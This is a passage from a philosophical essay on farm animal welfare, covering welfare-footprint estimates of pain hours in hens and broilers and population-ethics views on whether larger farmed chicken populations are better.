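Whether a lineage reshaped by its keeper has survived or been replaced depends on what one wanted to survive. If it was an unbroken line of parents and offspring, then cattle, broilers and half-domestic junglefowl all qualify. If it was a particular kind of animal, with the body and behavior to live without people, the broiler fails and the junglefowl is partway to failing. All species change over time, so change by itself can't count as replacement, or no species would ever have survived for long. What is unusual about the broiler is that its keepers chose the changes for their own purposes, and that these changes left it unable to live without them. It seems fair to say that the junglefowl's line survives in the broiler and that the junglefowl's way of life does not. (The same distinction matters for whether altered humans or AI systems could count as humanity's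 descendants.)

### Whether species have value in themselves

All of this assumes that the survival of a lineage is worth something, and philosophers disagree about why it would be. The least disputed reasons concern people. A species may later prove useful, for instance as the source of a drug, and economists call the benefit of keeping that possibility open its option value. Wild junglefowl hold most of their species' genetic diversity, which poultry breeders might need. Many people are also glad to know that tigers exist, even if they never see one. Cardillo thinks this explains the traditional concern for unusual species better than any theory of intrinsic value.

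*Duties to Endangered Species* asks whether people have a duty to the species itself, in addition to these obligations to other people. Some philosophers argue that they do, because each species continues a process that has run for several billion years. Causing an extinction permanently ends part of that process, which they say is worse than killing the same number of animals from a common species. Others compare a species to an organism, which can do well or badly over time even though its cells die and are replaced.

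Animal Ethics' *Why we should give moral consideration to individuals rather than species* rejects this. It argues that any sound reason for preserving a species has to concern the wellbeing of individuals, because only individuals can be harmed or benefited. A species has no experiences of its own, so saying that it is doing well can only mean that it is numerous, that it is secure, or that its members are doing well. Palmer's invaders show how much these can differ.

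Suppose the last hundred frogs of a species live long, healthy lives but never breed. The species ends, but no frog is worse off for it. Someone who thinks that only individuals count would have to say that nothing bad has happened, unless people or other animals are worse off without the frogs. Many people would still feel that the world had lost something.

That feeling is compatible with the individualist's main point, because something can be valuable in itself without being able to be harmed. People may think it wrong to burn a great painting that nobody will ever see again, without supposing that the fire hurts the painting. Similarly, a species could be worth preserving even if nothing is good or bad for it. This gives a reason to prevent extinctions, but it doesn't justify offsetting the suffering of individual cattle against a benefit to cattle as a species, because the species receives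 no benefit.

The reasons for valuing a lineage's survival also favor some versions of the lineage measure over others. The chance of future usefulness is a reason to protect distinct evolutionary history, to the extent that branch length tracks features. The pleasure people take in knowing that tigers exist, and the belief that a species has value in itself, are reasons to prevent extinction. None of these is a reason to want more copies of the same genes. Once cattle are secure as a species, another hundred million of them add little or nothing to the species' usefulness, distinctness or chance of survival, so whether it is good for those animals to exist depends on how they live.

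## Measuring how well individual animals live

There are three main accounts of what makes an animal's life go well. On one, only feelings matter, so a life is good to the extent that its pleasures outweigh its suffering. On another, a life goes well when the animal gets what it wants. On a third, an animal does well when its body is healthy and it behaves as members of its species normally do.

These accounts can disagree about how to house hens. A laying hen in a conventional cage cannot build a nest, forage or bathe in dust. In an aviary, a barn with several levels and no cages, she can do all three, but she may be more likely to break her keel, the ridge of her breastbone. Someone who cares about preferences will probably favor the aviary, since hens seek out nests and high perches. Someone who equates good functioning with physical health might favor the cage. On the feelings account,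 the answer depends on whether hens suffer more from frustration in the cage or from broken keels in the aviary.

The accounts diverge further when people can change the hen as well as her housing. Suppose a breeder produced a hen with no urge to nest. She would lose nothing by having nowhere to build a nest if we judge her welfare by her feelings or preferences, but if we judge it by her functioning, she would lack a normal part of a hen's life whether or not she missed it.

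### From a list of harms to hours in pain

The scientists Wladimir Alonso and Cynthia Schuck-Paim developed a method for estimating how long animals spend in pain, where "pain" means any unpleasant feeling, including hunger, fear and boredom. The method belongs to the feelings account, since the Welfare Footprint Institute's *The Welfare Footprint Framework* describes welfare as ultimately a matter of what animals feel.

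A researcher begins by describing a production system and listing the harms that animals in it suffer, such as lameness or heat stress. She divides each harm into stages, because pain changes over time. For a trout suffocating in air, the stages run from alarm at leaving the water to failing brain activity. She then estimates how long each stage lasts and how much of it the animal spends at each of four intensities:

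- Annoying pain is unpleasant, but the animal can ignore it most of the time and carries on as usual.
- Hurtful pain is on the animal's mind most of the time. It still eats and forages, but has less interest in anything less essential.
- Disabling pain is continuously distressing and makes enjoyment impossible. The animal moves little and pays little attention to its surroundings.
- Excruciating pain is intolerable even for a few seconds. In humans, it is the level at which many people would rather die than endure it.

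Researchers can't observe these intensities directly, so they infer them from behavior, physiology, the effect of painkillers and reasoning about what pain evolved to do. According to the Welfare Footprint Institute's *Frequently asked questions*, they mark each piece of evidence as consistent with a given intensity, inconsistent with it, ruling it out or unclear, and then divide 100 percent among the intensities. In an example from *Pain-Track*, which sets out the notation for this step, the first stage of a leg fracture lasts 60 minutes and is rated 10 percent excruciating (6 minutes), 70 percent disabling (42 minutes) and 20 percent hurtful (12 minutes).

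The last step is to allow for how common each harm is and add everything up:

time at one intensity = sum over all harms of (share of animals affected × sum over stages of (length of stage × share of stage at that intensity))

If 30 percent of a flock broke a leg in this way, the first stage would add 1.8 minutes of excruciating pain, 12.6 of disabling pain and 3.6 of hurtful pain to the average bird's total. Researchers enter ranges for uncertain quantities, and a computer draws thousands of values from them to show how much the total could vary.

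Being unable to nest, forage and so on causes a caged hen about 3,040 hours of hurtful pain and 320 hours of disabling pain, according to the Welfare Footprint Institute. Keel fractures cause the average cage-free hen less, about 1,440 hours of hurtful pain and 100 hours of disabling pain. Caged hens break their keels too, so a fair comparison has to include every harm in both systems. The Institute estimates that moving a hen from a cage to an aviary spares her about 2,300 hours of hurtful pain and 275 hours of disabling pain, with a range of 180 to 370 for the latter.

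The Institute does not count death itself as a harm, so a painless slaughter would add nothing to any of these totals. *Welfare-Adjusted Life Years (WALY)* proposes a measure that counts early death by adding the years of life lost to the years lived in poor welfare, with the latter weighted by severity. If a dog is ill for half a year at a severity of 0.4 and then dies six years early, the illness contributes 0.2 years and the death contributes 6. Nearly all the harm on this measure comes from the death, which the Institute would leave out. The choice of whether to count early death matters most for animals that farmers kill young.

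### The broiler estimates

In 2022 Schuck-Paim and Alonso used the method to compare two kinds of broiler. Conventional birds gain 61 grams a day and reach 2.5 kilograms at 42 days, while slower-growing birds gain about 45 grams a day and reach the same weight at 56 days. Animal charities campaign for slower-growing breeds as part of a set of standards called the Better Chicken Commitment. The study tested the worry that these birds might suffer two more weeks of pain because they live two weeks longer.

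The Welfare Footprint Institute's *The Better Chicken Commitment* estimates how much pain the change it studies averts, both in time and as a percentage. Dividing the time by the percentage gives the total time in pain for each kind of bird.

| Intensity | Conventional bird | Slower-growing bird | Averted (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurtful | 330 hours | 250 hours | 79 hours (−99 to 260) |
| Disabling | 50 hours | 17 hours | 33 hours (13 to 53) |
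| Excruciating | 32 seconds | 7 seconds | 25 seconds (5 to 45) |

Slower-growing birds do better because they go lame less often and later in life. Their bones have more time to develop before they have to carry a heavy body. They also overheat less. Our World in Data's *Adopting slower-growing breeds of chicken would reduce animal suffering significantly* (2023) adds that "annoying" pain rises slightly, probably because the birds live longer.

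The estimates attribute about 380 hours of hurtful or disabling pain to each conventional broiler, including a share of its mother's hunger. Breeding birds carry the same genes for fast growth and would become obese if they ate freely, so farmers restrict their feed, sometimes to one meal every two days. The Institute estimates that hunger causes each breeding hen at least 2,000 hours of disabling pain and 4,170 hours of hurtful pain. If she has about 140 chicks, each chick's share is 14 hours of disabling pain and 30 of hurtful pain. Without that share, the broiler itself feels about 336 hours of pain, which is nearly half of the 714 or so hours it spends awake in its life, at 17 hours a day.

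The averages also hide differences between broilers. A bird that dies of ascites, a form of heart and lung failure in which fluid fills the abdomen, spends nearly 40 minutes in excruciating pain. If ascites were the only source of such pain, an average of 32 seconds would mean that about one bird in 75 suffered it for that long and the others felt none.

The Institute describes its estimates as minimums, since it left out infections, skin sores, muscle disorders and other harms that are more common in fast-growing birds. But it counts overlapping pains separately, even though it accepts that a strong pain can block out a weaker one. A bird that is lame and too hot for the same five hours adds ten hours to the total. It isn't clear whether this double counting outweighs the omissions. The published figures also don't entirely agree. The article with the hen figures puts lameness alone at 54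 hours of disabling pain for the average fast-growing broiler, which is more than the 50 hours that the main results imply for all harms together.

The finding that slower-growing birds suffer less is more reliable than the totals, because many of the errors affect both kinds of bird. Its weakest part is the estimate for hurtful pain, whose range includes 99 more hours for slower-growing birds. Even then, they would suffer less overall if an hour of disabling pain is more than three times as bad as an hour of hurtful pain, since they would still avoid 33 hours of disabling pain. If they avoided only 13 hours, the low end of the range for disabling pain, an hour of it would have to be nearly eight times as bad.

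Evidence from ordinary farms is also limited. The Institute found detailed lameness scores for slower-growing breeds only in experimental trials. *An analysis of the welfare of fast-growing and slower-growing strains of broiler chicken* warns that these breeds differ considerably. It adds that researchers usually examine birds near slaughter weight, so they can miss problems that appear early and then clear up.

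The comparison also assumes that farmers slaughter both kinds of bird at the same weight, which they might not do. Faunalytics' *The Unintended Consequences Of Slow-Growing Chickens* describes an economic model in which farmers choose the most profitable weight. In one American scenario, disabling pain fell by 75 percent but the number of birds rose by 48 percent, so the benefit to each bird is only part of the effect.

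Schuck-Paim, Alonso and colleagues (2025) compare the benefit with its cost in the *Nature Food* article *The Welfare Footprint Framework can help balance animal welfare with other food system priorities*. They estimate that each extra dollar per kilogram of meat averts 15 to 100 hours of intense pain. At that rate, if slower-growing chicken cost an extra 50 cents a kilogram, the reform would avert about 8 to 50 hours. They also report that slower-growing birds spend at least 33 fewer hours in intense pain, but this repeats the 2022 figure, and the method's developers are among the article's authors, so it isn't independent confirmation.

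### Whether other experts would reach the same figures

The method depends so much on judgment that another team might reach quite different totals from the same evidence. William McAuliffe tested this for the think tank Rethink Priorities in *Interrater reliability of the Cumulative Pain Framework*. He picked four of the Institute's estimates at random and asked three specialists in chicken welfare who had never used the method to redo them. Two estimates concerned acute harms, fatal electrocution at slaughter and the fractures hens suffer when workers remove them from the barn. The other two concerned chronic harms, long-term peritonitis (an abdominal infection) in hens and heat stress in slower-growing broilers. The raters worked separately and could use only the studies that the Institute had cited.

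McAuliffe measured agreement by how much the raters' 95 percent ranges overlapped, dividing the part that two ranges share by the full span they cover. If one rater says 10 to 30 hours and another says 20 to 40, they share 10 hours out of 30, for a score of one third. The average score was usually below one half, which suggests the raters were too sure of their estimates. A low score does not always mean a large disagreement, though. For electrocution, the ranges barely overlapped but differed only by seconds.

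The raters agreed more about the intensity of the acute harms than of the chronic ones, and heat stress seemed the hardest to judge. This is a problem for the broiler estimates, because nearly all of a broiler's hours in pain come from lasting conditions such as lameness. The experts are likely to agree most about the few seconds of the most intense pain and less about the hundreds of hours of less intense pain. Since all the raters read the same studies, the test also doesn't measure how much they would differ if each chose the evidence.

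The test was mildly reassuring about whether the Institute exaggerates. The Institute gave a longer total time in pain than the other raters for only one of the four harms, and it used the excruciating category more sparingly. But one of its low estimates was for heat stress in slower-growing birds, the breeds it recommends, so that estimate could equally reflect caution or a bias toward reform. The Institute replied that it tries to be conservative about every system and leaves out some harms that are worse on conventional farms. It now combines the judgments of several independent raters, which should reduce individual quirks but won't remove an error they all share.

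The Institute also argues that experts would still disagree if they didn't use numbers. One expert may call a condition severe because it is intense, another because it lasts a long time and a third because it affects many animals. It cites a 2008 study in which 24 experts scored the same welfare hazards and agreed very little. With numbers, readers can at least find out which judgment the experts disagree about. This is a good reason to publish the estimates, but it doesn't make any particular estimate more reliable.

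### Weighing pains against each other and against pleasure

Even perfect estimates of time spent in pain would not show how to combine the four intensities into one total. No experiment has established how many hours of hurtful pain are as bad as one hour of disabling pain, and the Institute declines to choose a number. It suggests instead calculating the ratio at which two systems would be equally bad. If hens in one system spend 1,000 hours in hurtful pain and hens in another spend 5 hours in disabling pain, the two are equally bad only if disabling pain is 200 times worse. Anyone who thinks it is less than 200 times worse should prefer the second system.

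Often the answer doesn't depend on the exchange rate. On the central estimates, slower-growing broilers have less pain at all three of the stronger intensities, so only an unusual weighting of annoying pain could reverse the result. The exchange rate matters much more when a charity must choose between reducing brief agony and reducing long-lasting pain. In the Institute's slaughter figures, the worst death is that of a bird still conscious when it enters the scalding tank, which involves 116 seconds of excruciating pain. The worst case of lameness involves about 440 hours of disabling pain. For the scalding to be worse, excruciating pain would have to be more than 13,000 times as bad as disabling pain. Some people would reject a ratio that high, while others think no amount of lesser pain is as bad as torture.

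Pleasure is even harder to include. The Institute has a matching scale that runs from satisfaction through joy and euphoria to bliss, based on how absorbed an animal is in what it is doing. But researchers have fewer reliable signs of pleasure than of injury and disease, and nobody knows how much pleasure makes up for an hour of pain. The pain totals can therefore show that one farm is better than another, but not whether life on either is worth living.

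*Farmed animals may have positive lives now or in a few decades?* assumes that every waking hour free of the three stronger pains is as good as an hour of hurtful pain is bad. With 16 waking hours a day, a conventional broiler has about 670 waking hours. Subtracting the 336 hours of pain that it feels itself leaves about 335 good hours, against 300 hurtful and 36 disabling ones. These would roughly balance if disabling pain were no worse than hurtful pain, but it is worse by definition, so the life comes out negative. However, nothing in the evidence shows that an hour of sitting quietly in a crowded barn is as good as an hour of hurtful pain is bad. If sitting there is only mildly pleasant, the life is much worse than this calculation suggests. If many of the pains overlap, the life is somewhat better.

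### How much a chicken can feel

All these estimates also assume that chickens feel pain, and that their worst pain belongs in the same category as a human's. The Institute calls differences in the capacity to feel one of the deepest unknowns in science. A chicken's most intense pain might match human agony, or be no worse than what a human would call hurtful. Time may also pass faster or slower for a chicken than for a person.

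This uncertainty largely cancels out in comparisons between chickens. If chickens feel only a tenth as much as people, both breeds of broiler suffer a tenth as much, and the slower-growing one is still better off. In comparisons across species, the uncertainty can change the answer. *The Welfare Impact of Heat Stress in South American Beef Cattle* applies the same method to cattle, but an hour of disabling pain may not be equally bad for a cow and a hen. The Institute leaves its main estimates unadjusted and offers an optional last step in which users state their assumptions about each species and rescale the results.

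Budolfson, Fischer and Scovronick (2023), in *Animal welfare*, describe new methods for putting humans and animals on a common scale. Such methods often rely on a species' welfare range, the distance between the best and the worst that its members can feel. One estimate puts a chicken's range at about a third of a human's, with a 90 percent interval from 0.2 percent to 87 percent. Simply multiplying a broiler's 50 hours of disabling pain by the ends of this interval gives the equivalent of 6 minutes to 43 hours of the same pain in a human. The interval is too wide to establish whether a chicken's suffering matters a great deal or hardly at all compared with a person's. Still, the estimate makes it hard to justify leaving chickens out, because even a small amount of suffering per bird adds up to a lot across tens of billions of birds.

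### Wild lives as a baseline

Animals can live badly in the wild as well as on farms. Wild animals go hungry, catch diseases and carry parasites, and most die young because animals produce far more offspring than are needed to replace the parents. If a junglefowl hen hatches 20 chicks over her life and the population stays the same size, on average only two of them live to breed. For a frog that lays thousands of eggs, the proportion that survives is far smaller.

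How bad this makes life in the wild depends on whether one averages over lives or over days. If the 18 chicks live for ten days each and the two survivors for three years, nine in ten lives are very short and probably end in hunger, cold or predation. Yet the survivors account for more than 90 percent of all the days that the 20 birds live, and on a typical day they are healthy adults looking for food. Early death also limits how much an animal can suffer. A chick that dies at ten days has been awake for about 170 hours, half the time that a conventional broiler spends in hurtful or disabling pain.

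Experts tend to think that chickens fare better in nature than on conventional farms. In one survey, 27 experts rated nature second only to backyard flocks and put conventional broiler farms below the line for acceptable welfare. Three of them put nature below that line too. The survey collected opinions rather than measurements of wild birds. The Institute says its method also works for wild animals, but researchers would have to find out how often junglefowl go hungry or fall ill and how long each episode lasts, which is hard with shy birds in a forest.

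The same caution applies to gorillas and other animals that people have mostly left alone. The fact that a gorilla lives as gorillas always have is little evidence of how well it lives. Even in an undisturbed forest, where people do it no harm, it can fall ill, get hurt in a fight or lose an infant.

We can estimate some of the harm that people do to chickens without knowing how well wild junglefowl live. The comparison between the two broiler breeds holds species, setting and slaughter weight fixed. Its central estimate is that about two-thirds of a conventional broiler's disabling pain comes from people's choice to raise a faster-growing bird.

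## Combining numbers with welfare

Even if we knew exactly how well every chicken lived, we would still have to decide whether their number matters. If a good life is a good thing, a large flock of contented birds seems better than a small one, and farmers might even benefit animals by breeding them. People have defended meat-eating this way since at least the nineteenth century.

### The larder argument

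The English writer Leslie Stephen argued in the 1890s that nobody has a stronger interest in the demand for bacon than the pig, because without that demand there would be no pigs. Heikkinen (2025), in *Can We Eat Animals Whose Existence Depends on It?*, quotes his remark that the pig dies early "but he makes a good bargain of it". Unlike Budiansky, Stephen claims that the individual animal benefits, rather than its species, so the objection that a species cannot benefit does not apply to his argument.

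Henry Salt, a campaigner for vegetarianism, called this reasoning the "logic of the larder". In *The Philosopher and the Pig* (1896), he imagines a pig answering that nobody consulted it about being born, and that Stephen had decided to eat pork before he looked for a moral reason. Salt's main objection, in *A Metaphysic of the Larder* (1923), is that we can call an existing animal happy or unhappy, but "of non-existence we can predicate nothing", so breeding an animal does not make it better off than it was before. He credited the point to an 1883 House of Commons debate on pigeon-shooting. Sir Herbert Maxwell had said that a pigeon would rather live and be shot at than not live at all, and W. E. Forster replied that the House had to consider a pigeon in existence, not one before existence.

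Salt also thought the argument would excuse far too much. Fox-hunters and people who bred guinea pigs for experiments were already using it, and he pointed out that slave-breeders, or cannibals who raised their own victims, could use it too. In a letter, *Benevolence to the Non-Existent*, he wrote that our duties to animals begin at their birth.

The objection about logic is weaker than it looks. If we can never compare a life with nonexistence, we can't say that an animal in constant agony would have been better off never living, but most people think we can say this. Heikkinen suggests that a defender of the larger argument can avoid the comparison by claiming only that an animal has no complaint about an act that caused it to exist if its life is not worse than nonexistence.

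Salt's other objection is stronger, although the philosopher Abelard Podgorski offers a partial answer. A farmer decides both whether a pig exists and how it lives, so the pig has a complaint against the farmer, who could have treated it better, but someone buying bacon affects only whether future pigs exist. Podgorski compares the buyer to a person who learns from an oracle that buying a chocolate bar will somehow lead to the birth of a boy whose family will treat him cruelly, but who will be glad to be alive. Podgorski thinks buying the chocolate is permissible, even though the family acts wrongly. Heikkinen rejects this defense and notes that it would not cover milk, since demand for milk leads farmers to impregnate cows that already exist.

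A dominant power that breeds another species is in the same position as a farmer, because it controls both how many animals there are and how they live. Having created them does not excuse treating them badly. Some philosophers who reject Stephen's talk of bargains still accept that the world might be better for containing them. Peter Singer, who wrote *Animal Liberation*, now allows that eating meat may be permissible if it causes happy animals to exist and new happy animals replace the ones that die.

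### Total, average and critical-level views

Population ethics compares outcomes in which different numbers of individuals exist. Greaves's *Population axiology* sets out the main rules for ranking them. Let n be the number of individuals who ever live and w their average lifetime welfare, where a life with zero welfare is neither good nor bad for the individual who lives it.

- Total view: value = n × w
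- Average view: value = w
- Critical-level view: value = n × (w − c), where c is a fixed level, usually above zero, that a life must exceed to make the world better

The table applies these rules to three invented populations of chickens, with a critical level of 0.5.

| Population | Birds | Welfare per bird | Total | Average | Critical-level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestral flock | 10 million | +2 | 20 million | 2 | 15 million |
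| Farm I | 20 billion | +0.1 | 2 billion | 0.1 | −8 billion |
| Farm II | 20 billion | −1 | −20 billion | −1 | −30 billion |

Farm I ranks highest of the three on the total view, and the ancestral flock ranks highest on the other two views. Farm I leads on the total view only because of its size, and with fewer than 200 million birds it would fall behind the flock. On the critical-level view, any threshold above about 0.1 puts the flock ahead, so the result doesn't depend on setting it as high as 0.5.

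Farm II comes last on every view. Doubling it to 40 billion birds would lower its total to −40 billion, so on the total view a larger population is better only if the additional lives are good. Someone who cites the number of chickens as evidence that chickens are doing well therefore assumes that most have lives worth living.

These scores are for whole lives, so for real chickens we should count the birds hatched over a period rather than those alive at one time. The flock's score of +2 may also be too high, because many wild chicks die within days of hatching. If the average wild life were worth only 0.05, Farm I would win on the average view too. It would still lose on the critical-level view, because it has far more birds below the threshold.

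### The repugnant conclusion

The argument for the total view is that if one good life makes the world better, a second one should as well, and it is hard to see why its value would depend on how many others there are. But in 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that this view has a consequence he found unacceptable. For any population of at least ten billion people with very good lives, some much larger population would be better, even though its members have lives "barely worth living". He called this the repugnant conclusion. The total view ranks Farm I above the ancestral flock for the same reason.

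Someone who rejects the total view can still be led to the Repugnant Conclusion, because Parfit also reached it by steps that each look harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* (2006) explains the argument, which works for birds as well as people. The first step adds another 10 million birds at +1 to the 10 million at +2, without affecting the original group. The new birds have good lives and nobody is worse off, so the change does not seem to make things worse. The second step evens out the two groups so that all 20 million birds live at +1.6. This looks like an improvement because it raises the total from 30 million to 32 million, raises the average from 1.5 to 1.6, and removes the inequality. It follows that 20 million birds at +1.6 are better than the original flock. Each repetition doubles the number of birds and lowers their welfare by a fifth,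 so after 13 rounds there are about 82 billion birds at +0.11.

Parfit suggested that some goods are so valuable that no amount of lesser goods can replace them. On the way down to the last population, people lose Mozart, then Haydn, then Venice, until they have only "muzak and potatoes". But the quality of a life can decline through a series of tiny changes, each no bigger than a pinprick. If the best days are worth more than any number of the worst, then somewhere in the series there must be two kinds of day that are almost equally good, yet some number of the better kind is worth more than any number of the other.

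Other philosophers accept the repugnant conclusion or do not treat it as a decisive objection. *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), a statement by 29 philosophers and economists, argues that a theory can imply the conclusion and still be adequate. Some of the 29 think that people cannot picture very large numbers, or that people imagine a life barely worth living as worse than it is. The statement also notes that Parfit himself later wrote that it had been a mistake to reject strong arguments just because their conclusions seemed implausible.

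Another of their reasons is that the enormous population may never be possible in practice. This is less reassuring in the case of chickens, since people already raise tens of billions of them every year. If those lives were slightly good, the total view would favor the existing industry over a small flock living well. The philosopher Vera Flocke uses this point against animal advocates who aim to maximize welfare. She doesn't endorse the larder argument, but she thinks the advocates' assumptions bring them very close to it.

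Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford, raises a similar problem about people in an interview that Qureshi and Wiblin published. If wild animals' lives are slightly better than neutral, enough of them could outweigh a smaller number of flourishing human lives, so on the total view it might be better for people to give way to wildlife. Someone who thinks autonomy or deep knowledge makes a human life incomparably better can reject this conclusion, but then has to answer the objection about tiny changes.

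### The costs of averages and critical levels

The average view fits what people usually mean when they ask how well a species is doing. Someone about to live as a randomly chosen chicken would want average welfare to be as high as possible and would not care how many other chickens there were. The view also blocks the first step of Parfit's argument, because adding the birds at +1 lowers the average.

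The main problem with the average view is that adding miserable lives can count as an improvement. Suppose a second farm with 20 billion birds at −0.9 opens alongside Farm II. The average rises from −1 to −0.95, so the world is better on this view, even though 20 billion more birds have bad lives. In Parfit's version, one person suffers constant torture, and on the average view, adding millions of people who suffer almost as badly would make the world better.

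On the average view, adding bad lives can even be better than adding good ones, which philosophers call the sadistic conclusion. Adding 1 million birds at −1 to the ancestral flock lowers the average to about 1.7, while adding 10 million birds at +1 instead lowers it to 1.5.

The critical-level view avoids the repugnant conclusion without treating extra misery as an improvement, since every additional life below the threshold lowers the score. The value of adding a bird also doesn't depend on how well the others live. But this view implies the sadistic conclusion too. Farm I scores −8 billion even though all its birds have lives worth living, while a farm with 5 billion birds at −1 would score −7.5 billion and rank higher. Lowering the critical level makes such cases less extreme, but then a vast population just above it can outrank any number of excellent lives. Greaves describes this as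 a dilemma, and *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) proves a related result, that under a few modest assumptions, any view that rules out a weak form of the sadistic conclusion implies a weak form of the repugnant one.

Choosing a threshold is harder with more than one species. Some economists give people a higher critical level than other animals, arguing that people care about their own past and future. *Multi-species population ethics with critical levels* (Cato and Ishida, 2022) shows that if the animals' level is zero and the human one is higher, enough animals with barely good lives outrank any human population. For example, with levels of 0.5 for people and zero for chickens, Farm I's 2 billion outranks 20 million people at +50, who score 990 million. Raising the animals' level above zero prevents this exact result, but then a few animals in misery can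 rank above many whose lives are slightly good. A rule that always puts human lives first avoids both results, but Cato and Ishida call it speciesist.

*Population Ethics*, an introduction to the subject, lists compromises called variable-value theories, which behave like the total view for small populations and like the average view for large ones. The standard version still implies the sadistic conclusion. Philosophers have since proved that no ranking can satisfy several very plausible conditions at once, and Greaves concludes that choosing a view seems to mean choosing which intuition to give up.

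### Views on which only existing beings count

Under all three formulas, a new life can make the world better or worse. Many people think instead that morality concerns only those who exist, or will exist whatever we do. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that "we are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Such views are called person-affecting, although they can apply to any animal that has welfare.

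The best argument for them is that welfare matters because it matters to someone. In *Person-affecting utilitarianism*, the philosopher Ralf Bader objects that impersonal theories treat individuals as "mere containers" of good. A farmer who fills a barn with slightly contented hens to raise the world's total welfare seems to make that mistake. *Duty and the Beast* (2019) applies a similar idea to the larder argument, proposing that an outcome is morally good only if failing to bring it about would be bad for someone. If nobody breeds a particular pig, there is no pig for whom that is bad, so Stephen can't claim that eating bacon does any good of this kind.

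This idea is hard to turn into a ranking. If adding a bird leaves the world exactly as good as before, then adding a bird at +1 and adding the same bird at +2 are each exactly as good as adding none, and so as good as each other, although the bird is better off at +2. If we instead count only individuals who exist in both of the outcomes we are comparing, we have no reason to prefer the ancestral flock to Farm II, because the flock, Farm I and Farm II contain different birds.

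The same problem affects ordinary farm reforms. A farmer who switches to a slower-growing breed doesn't spare any broiler from lameness, because the chicks that would have gone lame never exist and different chicks hatch instead. Parfit described a human version in which one woman can protect the child she is already carrying from a disability by accepting a simple treatment. Another woman can avoid having a child with the same disability by waiting a few months to conceive, but she will then have a different child. He thought both women had equally strong reasons to act. If he was right, a view that counts only individuals who will exist whichever choice is made leaves out much of what is good about switching to slower-growing chickens.

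Many people therefore adopt an asymmetry, holding that it is bad to create a miserable life but that there is no moral reason to create a happy one. On this view, creating Farm II is bad and creating Farm I is neutral, which is probably close to what most critics of the larder argument believe. But if one bird in a thousand in the ancestral flock had a bad life, that bird would count against creating the flock and the other 999 would not count in its favor, so it would be better not to have the flock.

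### Giving priority to suffering

Suffering-focused views place more weight on reducing suffering than on increasing happiness, mainly because happiness usually can't compensate the one who suffers. If a thousand hens enjoy a dust bath, that does nothing for a hen with a broken keel bone. Some pain also seems so urgent that an equal amount of pleasure could not balance it.

Giving suffering slightly more weight than pleasure can change whether a life close to zero counts as positive or negative. Suppose that each bird in the ancestral flock has 3 units of pleasure and 1 of suffering, and that each bird on Farm I has 1 unit of pleasure and 0.9 of suffering. These figures give the same totals as before. If we count suffering double, the flock's total is still positive, at +10 million, but Farm I's falls from +2 billion to −16 billion. Any weight above about 1.1 makes Farm I's total negative.

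In the extreme version, negative utilitarianism, only suffering counts. Both farms and the flock are then worse than having no chickens, and any population in which anyone ever suffers is worse than no population, however happy its members are otherwise. Mogensen says the view is one of the main sources of arguments that human extinction would be desirable, a conclusion he rejects. Milder versions avoid this by letting enough happiness outweigh some suffering, but their defenders have to choose how much weight to give each, and they can't determine that from the evidence about chickens.

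### Where zero lies

Someone who has settled on a view still needs to know where to place zero on the welfare scale. In *The structure of critical sets*, Bossert, Cato and Kamaga define a neutral life as one that is neither better nor worse for the individual than a life without any experiences. Cato and Ishida instead use the level at which living longer is no better or worse for the individual than dying. A broiler that was comfortable for four weeks and then went badly lame might have a life that meets the first standard, while its fifth week falls below the second. Some signatories of the 2021 statement doubt that "a life worth living" has any clear meaning outside a particular context.

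Moving the zero point on the welfare scale changes the totals in the same way as changing the critical level, but it means something different. Someone who scores Farm I at −8 billion because they use a critical level of 0.5 still accepts that its birds have lives worth living. Someone who thinks zero belongs 0.5 higher on the scale believes that the birds would be better off without those lives.

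A small shift in the zero point can reverse the total view's ranking. If zero should be 0.2 higher, Farm I's birds are at −0.1, and its total changes from 2 billion to −2 billion. If zero should be 1.1 lower, Farm II's birds are at +0.1 and Farm II beats the ancestral flock. The average view gives the same order wherever zero is, because the shift changes every average by the same amount.

Kuruc and McFadden, whose method *Existence Value* summarizes, locate farmed animals on a human scale with an imaginary lottery. They ask what standard of living would leave a person indifferent between having it for certain and tossing a coin to wake up as either a factory-farmed animal or a human in extreme poverty. If the person is indifferent, the certain life must be worth the average of the other two, so:

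value of the farmed life = 2 × value of the certain life − value of the life in extreme poverty

If life in extreme poverty is worth +1, and a person would accept a guaranteed life worth +0.2 in place of an even chance of that life or a farmed chicken's, the chicken's life is worth −0.6. This method makes the judgment explicit, but it measures how people imagine life as a chicken, and they may imagine far more boredom or dread in a barn than a chicken feels.

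By the pain estimates, a conventional broiler's life is worth living only if its 335 or so ordinary hours, awake and free of serious pain, make up for its 300 hours of hurtful pain and 36 of disabling pain. The table shows how good an ordinary hour would have to be, where 1 means as good as an hour of hurtful pain is bad. The figures for the slower-growing bird are based on 16 waking hours a day and the Welfare Footprint Institute's pain totals, and are slightly too high because those totals include a share of the mother's hunger. The table leaves out the few seconds of excruciating pain for both birds.

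| Badness of disabling pain, relative to hurtful pain | Ordinary hour needed, conventional broiler | Ordinary hour needed, slower-growing broiler |
|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 5 times as bad | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 10 times as bad | 2.0 | 0.7 |

An ordinary hour in a crowded barn is unlikely to reach 1, so the conventional broiler's life is probably below zero. The slower-growing bird's life is much harder to judge. Different assumptions about pain could change either result. *Farmed animals may have positive lives now or in a few decades?* describes how its author cut an earlier guess for the intensity of disabling pain by 90%, and agreed that fairly small changes to some such guesses could turn farmed animals' lives from bad to good. A very demanding standard for zero would also put many wild animals' lives below zero, so anyone who uses such a standard to condemn farms cannot also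 assume that life in the wild is good.

Slower-growing birds live better than an equal number of conventional broilers wherever zero lies, but its position matters for judging the extra birds that a reform may require. With the slowest-growing breed that Chan and colleagues considered, farms would kill 27 percent more birds a year. If those birds' lives are bad, total welfare improves only if each life is at least 21 percent less bad than a conventional broiler's. If their lives are good, the extra birds raise the total further, and Stephen's argument has some force for them even though it fails for the broilers that most farms raise now.

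## Freedom as a measure

Even if a slower-growing broiler has a life worth living, a farmer decides where it lives, what it eats and when it dies. In the pain estimates, this control counts as a harm only if it makes the bird feel worse. Measuring freedom as well as welfare adds something only if a lack of freedom can be bad for an animal in some other way. Philosophers disagree about whether it can, partly because they mean different things by freedom.

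### Three meanings of freedom

Cochrane (2009), in *Do animals have an interest in liberty?*, sets out three meanings that are common in political philosophy.

- Absence of interference, or negative liberty, means that nobody blocks or constrains what one does. A horse on open grassland has it, and a horse in a locked stable does not.
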